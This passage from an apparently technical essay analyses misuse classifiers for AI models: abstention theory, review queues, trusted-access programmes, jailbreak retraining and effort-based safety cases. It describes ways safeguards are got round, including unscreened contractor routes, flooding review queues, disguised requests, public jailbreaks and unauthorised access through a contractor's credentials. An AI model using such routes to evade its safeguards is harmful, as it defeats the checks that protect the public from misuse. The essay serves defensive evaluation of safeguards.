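Statistical guarantees for a screen cover only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people working through outside vendors produced around 133 million exchanges on those platforms during that period. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so there were no alarms to prompt anyone to investigate.

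Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the retained transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is reassuring, but it is unknown how many high-risk transcripts the model missed.

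A gap like this limits what a better classifier can achieve. If a fifth of attacks take an unscreened route, a screen that detects 90% of the attacks it receives stops only 72% of all attacks. Raising its detection rate to 99% brings that to 79%. A developer also cannot assume that attacks are spread evenly over screened and unscreened routes, because attackers have a reason to look for unscreened ones. Constantin reports that Anthropic acknowledged a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

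The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is other gaps of the same kind. He writes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had literally gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

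## What can stand in for the condition

The margin condition matters because a classifier normally has to answer every request, even when no answer is much better than a guess. Chow's 1970 model lets the classifier abstain instead. A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, and abstaining incurs a loss of 1/2 − p. A coin flip has an average loss of 1/2, so when p is small, abstaining is only slightly better than guessing. A classifier that knew η would abstain whenever η was within p of 1/2.

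### A fast rate from a small discount

In *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy proved that this small discount is enough for a fast rate. Their algorithm's cost exceeds that of the best candidate that always answers by at most, up to constants,

(d/(n·p)) · log(n/d).

The result needs no margin condition, and the Bayes classifier need not be among the candidates.

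Suppose two candidates are almost tied on the training data but disagree on a share D of inputs. On each disputed input exactly one of them is right, so their average error there is 1/2. A combined classifier that answers where they agree and abstains where they disagree pays 1/2 − p on the disputed inputs, so it beats the average of the two by p·D. As before, chance can hide a difference of about √(d·D/n) between candidates. The excess is then at most about

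√(d·D/n) − p·D,

which never exceeds d/(4·n·p), whatever D is. More disputed inputs make the comparison noisier, but the saving from abstaining on them grows faster than the noise. (This is a simplified version of the proof.)

With d = 100 and a million labels, (d/n)·log(n/d) is about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 at the slow rate. But the bound also divides by p. The paper's own illustration is p = 0.01, which raises 0.0009 to 0.09, nine times worse than the slow rate. The algorithm still matches the slow rate up to a logarithm, so the developer loses little by using it. At this sample size, though, the new bound helps only if p is above about 0.09. With p = 0.01, it takes roughly 200 million labels to beat the slow rate. (These figures leave out constants.)

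The margin condition also limits the workload from abstentions. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy show that the share of inputs on which their algorithm abstains shrinks as n grows if a margin condition holds. With the same d and n, and again ignoring constants, that share is at most about 10% for α = 1 and 0.1% under a favourable Massart condition.

Abstention does little against disguised requests, because the algorithm abstains only where good candidate classifiers disagree. If none of them detects the disguise, they all label the request harmless.

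When a miss is much worse than a false block, the range of requests worth reviewing becomes very wide. Suppose a miss costs as much as 999 false blocks, and a review that always finds the right answer costs a fifth of a false block. Review is then the cheapest choice for every harm probability between 0.0002 and 0.8. In the invented table of requests, that includes every server scan and every exploit request, 9.9% of traffic. (This calculation extends Chow's model.)

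### Abstaining when attackers choose every input

Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, extended the result to sequences with no fixed distribution. Their algorithm weights N candidates by past performance and takes a weighted vote on each input. If 80% of the weight is on "harmful", it abstains with probability 40% and otherwise blocks. The closer the vote, the more often it abstains. Its expected regret is at most

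log N / (4p),

however long the sequence is and whoever chooses it. With log N = 100, that is 250 errors for p = 0.1 and 2,500 for p = 0.01. Without abstention, the corresponding bound for a million rounds is about 7,000.

The algorithm has to choose at random so that attackers can't predict its answers. It also has to receive the true label after every round, whether it answered or abstained. A misuse screen rarely receives the label of a request it allowed, so most deployed systems can't rely on this guarantee.

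Neu and Zhivotovskiy also let the cost of abstaining vary. If it is close to 1/2 in only a few rounds, the regret still grows more slowly than the general bound. They call this requirement Tsybakov's condition for abstention costs, and it has the same form as the margin condition. In our notation, if the share of rounds with a cost within t of 1/2 is at most C·t^α, then regret per round shrinks as

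(log N / T)^((1+α)/(2+α)),

the familiar fast rate. The condition now applies to the cost of review, which a developer can influence by hiring reviewers or buying computing power. Attackers can influence it too, by making reviewers busy.

### Filling the review queue

A service that handles 100 million exchanges a day and refers 0.01% of them creates 10,000 reviews a day. At six minutes each, that is full-time work for 125 people.

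Suppose, for illustration, that attackers add 90,000 ambiguous requests a day to 10,000 ordinary referrals. The added requests are less than 0.1% of traffic, but they make the queue ten times as long as the reviewers can handle. If the reviewers pick cases at random and the screen blocks the rest, 9,000 ordinary referrals are blocked without review. If the screen allows the rest, 81,000 of the attackers' requests get through. The theorems on clean-label attacks avoid this problem only because they do not penalize abstaining on an attacker's inputs.

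*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) models limited capacity by letting the classifier abstain on at most a fixed share of inputs. The best rule refers the inputs closest to η = 1/2 until it reaches that limit, so if attackers could produce inputs with η exactly 1/2, those would be referred first. The guarantee still requires a margin condition, now at each of the two cut-offs where the classifier switches between answering and abstaining.

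Their allowance for estimation error is also far too large for a misuse screen. With a million unlabelled requests, it is 3.3 percentage points, while the screen in the example above refers 0.01% of traffic. A developer could get a tighter count, but only by methods other than this theorem.

Referring requests to a larger model, as Anthropic's two-stage cascade does, greatly increases capacity, but it can't resolve real uncertainty about the sender if the larger model reads the same text.

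Developers can also give a weaker answer instead of deciding whether a request is harmful. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic routes certain cybersecurity and biology queries from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. This approach has no human review queue for attackers to fill. But a professional with a legitimate question gets less help, and the developer doesn't learn whether the request was harmful.

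### Giving the screen more information

Extra information, such as whether a verified security team sent a request, can turn an ambiguous group of requests into clear ones. For example, if half of 1,000 identical requests for an exploit come from people who mean harm, η is 0.5 based on the text alone, and even the best rule makes 500 errors.

| Sender | Requests | η | Best decision at c = 1/2 | Errors |
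|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified security team | 500 | 0.04 | allow | 20 |
| Anyone else | 500 | 0.96 | block | 20 |

The errors fall from 500 to 40. An account's history or the rest of a conversation can have the same effect.

Extra information never raises the Bayes risk as long as people don't change their behaviour in response, but it can make the margin condition fail. For example, if a group with η = 0.75 splits into equal halves at 0.5 and 1, the half at 0.5 consists of exact ties. The Bayes risk stays at 25%, so losing the condition does no harm here.

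A very low threshold makes verification less useful. At c = 0.001, the best rule blocks both rows of the table, and verified teams get through only if fewer than one in 1,000 of their requests is harmful. Attackers also have a reason to become verified. If 100 of the harmful requests in the second row came from verified accounts instead, η in the first row would rise to 0.2 and the total number of errors from 40 to 140. (All these figures are invented.)

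*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed a scheme of this kind for cybersecurity. A classifier blocks dual-use requests, such as those for proof-of-concept exploits, from most users, but authenticated researchers may make them. This makes classification easier, because it is usually clear whether a text asks for an exploit but often unclear why the sender wants one. Verification addresses the sender's purpose, but the classifier must still recognise exploit requests that unverified attackers have disguised.

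### Trusted access in 2026

Several developers now run access programmes for vetted users. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats these as a type of safeguard separate from monitors and safety training.

Approved users face fewer blocks on security work under the October 2026 terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February with automated identity checks and later added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised biology model that only approved organisations can use. The model became available outside the United States in September.

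| Programme and tier | Who can join | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or business check; multi-factor login |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Exploit development, authorised attacks on systems | Evidence of security work; background checks |
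| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some GPT-6 models, but not Astra | For individuals: identity check, paid plan and hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra; specialised cyber models | Approval of the organisation |
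| OpenAI, GPT‑Rosalind | Organisations | Specialised model for biology research | Public benefit, safety oversight, restricted access |

Verified users still face screening. Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. OpenAI warns approved users that it may still block or reroute a request that is "too ambiguous to safely complete". In its terms for participating companies, OpenAI forbids sharing credentials and makes the customer liable for misuse of them. OpenAI acknowledges on the accompanying page that these measures won't stop all misuse.

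Privacy is one objection. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports complaints about Anthropic's use of the verification company Persona. Anthropic may collect an image of a government identity document, including the holder's ID number and date of birth. A researcher who wants to study malware therefore has to add to the sensitive data that companies hold about him.

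Exclusion is harder to fix. The criteria in another October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* include the legal environment an organisation works in, and the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed access from some Blue accounts because of its own technical error and told their owners to reapply, without promising to restore it. In a forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April described completing the identity check on a new account and still being refused, though one post doesn't show how often this happens. Legitimate researchers left outside the programme are in the same group as attackers, and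 that group looks more suspicious the better verification works for everyone else.

Attackers can also use someone else's verified account. Hardware keys help because the login credential stays on a physical device and is much harder to phish, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains. But they don't stop an approved person from sharing access. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and guessed the model's location from information in an earlier leak, according to Fortune (2026). The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.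 Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor.

Even an accurate identity check doesn't show what someone will do with an answer. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases, for example, would probably have passed a check of their profession.

### Retraining on attacks

A developer can add attacks to the training data by collecting those that succeed or by searching for changes that fool the current classifier. The training distribution then includes known disguises, and the published tests of WildGuard and GPT-6 Astra suggest that this can greatly improve detection.

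Requests near the boundary are also useful. A pair such as the two disk-wiping requests, which differ by a few words but have different labels, shows the classifier which words matter. Picking requests with scores near the cut-off is less reliable, because it misses attacks that the classifier confidently misjudges and may select many requests that are truly ambiguous.

None of this guarantees protection against new attacks, because Kpotufe and Martinet's theorem does not cover disguises outside the training distribution, however many old ones the developer has collected. Language models often generalise, so the classifier may still recognise a new disguise, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

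How quickly the developer retrains may therefore matter more than how many old attacks it has collected. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys cheap ones on black markets and updates its models every 24 hours. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 20 days on average, at random times, and each works until the developer fixes it. If a fix takes one day, attackers have at least one working jailbreak about 5% of the time. If it takes 30 days, they have one about 78% of the time. (This calculation is not from the paper.) The time to fix is counted from when an attacker finds the jailbreak, which may be long before the developer hears of it.

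### Judging a screen by the effort needed to beat it

Excess risk is an average over traffic, so rare attackers barely affect it. Judging a screen by its worst possible miss is too strict, because someone with unlimited time will probably find a rewrite that passes almost any screen, and good and bad screens would then score the same. Attacker effort, measured as the time it takes to find such a rewrite, is a compromise between the two.

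Clymer and colleagues build their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, around this measure. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person has succeeded with after a given time. An answer counts in proportion to how helpful it is compared with one from an unguarded model. Banning the red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds the time it would take to get around a ban.

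The resulting curve is close to the quantity B from the theory of bounded attacks, the share of inputs for which an attacker can change the verdict, with hours of work in place of the attack radius r. (The comparison is an observation, not part of the paper.)

The developer then estimates whether the extra work would deter attackers. In the invented example below, 100 people a year consider an attack, and each one who completes the work has a 2% chance of success. Clymer and colleagues use full curves for effort and success instead of single numbers.

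| Situation | Months of work | People willing to do it | Expected successes per year | Increase due to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 12 | 10 | 0.2 | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 8 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Safeguards, but a jailbreak is public | 3 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

This calculation needs neither η nor α, and adding harmless traffic doesn't improve the result. The developer can also base a decision on it by comparing the increase with a limit set in advance. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as a way to connect tests with such decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to explore similar methods for estimating the risk that remains after safeguards.

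The main weakness is the last row, in which a jailbreak has become public. Clymer and colleagues address this by having the developer keep testing after release and correct problems within a month, a period they chose arbitrarily. The developer must also show that risk would stay below the limit if the safeguards suddenly stopped working during that time. In the example, a month without working safeguards would add about 0.07 expected successes if attacks were spread evenly over the year. These requirements make the argument much more credible, but only if the developer notices the failure.

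The estimates are also uncertain. Experts estimate the number of people willing to spend eight months on an attack, and an error in that number changes the answer as much as an error in the red-team results. The safety case covers novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to a state laboratory. It also assumes that red-teamers are on average more capable than the attackers they represent. Results from small teams are uncertain too, because even if 30 red-teamers all fail, as many as 10% of similar people could still succeed, at 95% confidence.

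Judging screens only by the effort needed to beat them would also favour a screen that blocks everything. Developers need a separate limit on false blocks, so they still need error rates on ordinary traffic. They can also use the theory of excess risk to judge whether more labels are likely to reduce false blocks or whether the remaining ones come from ambiguity. For rare attacks that could do great harm, effort is the better main measure, because a rough estimate of how hard a screen is to beat is more relevant to that risk than a precise average error rate over requests that almost never come from attackers.

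The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process, which Clymer and colleagues follow. The first step, before any testing, is to specify which attackers and which harm the safeguards are meant to stop. A margin exponent measured on all traffic gives no information about either.
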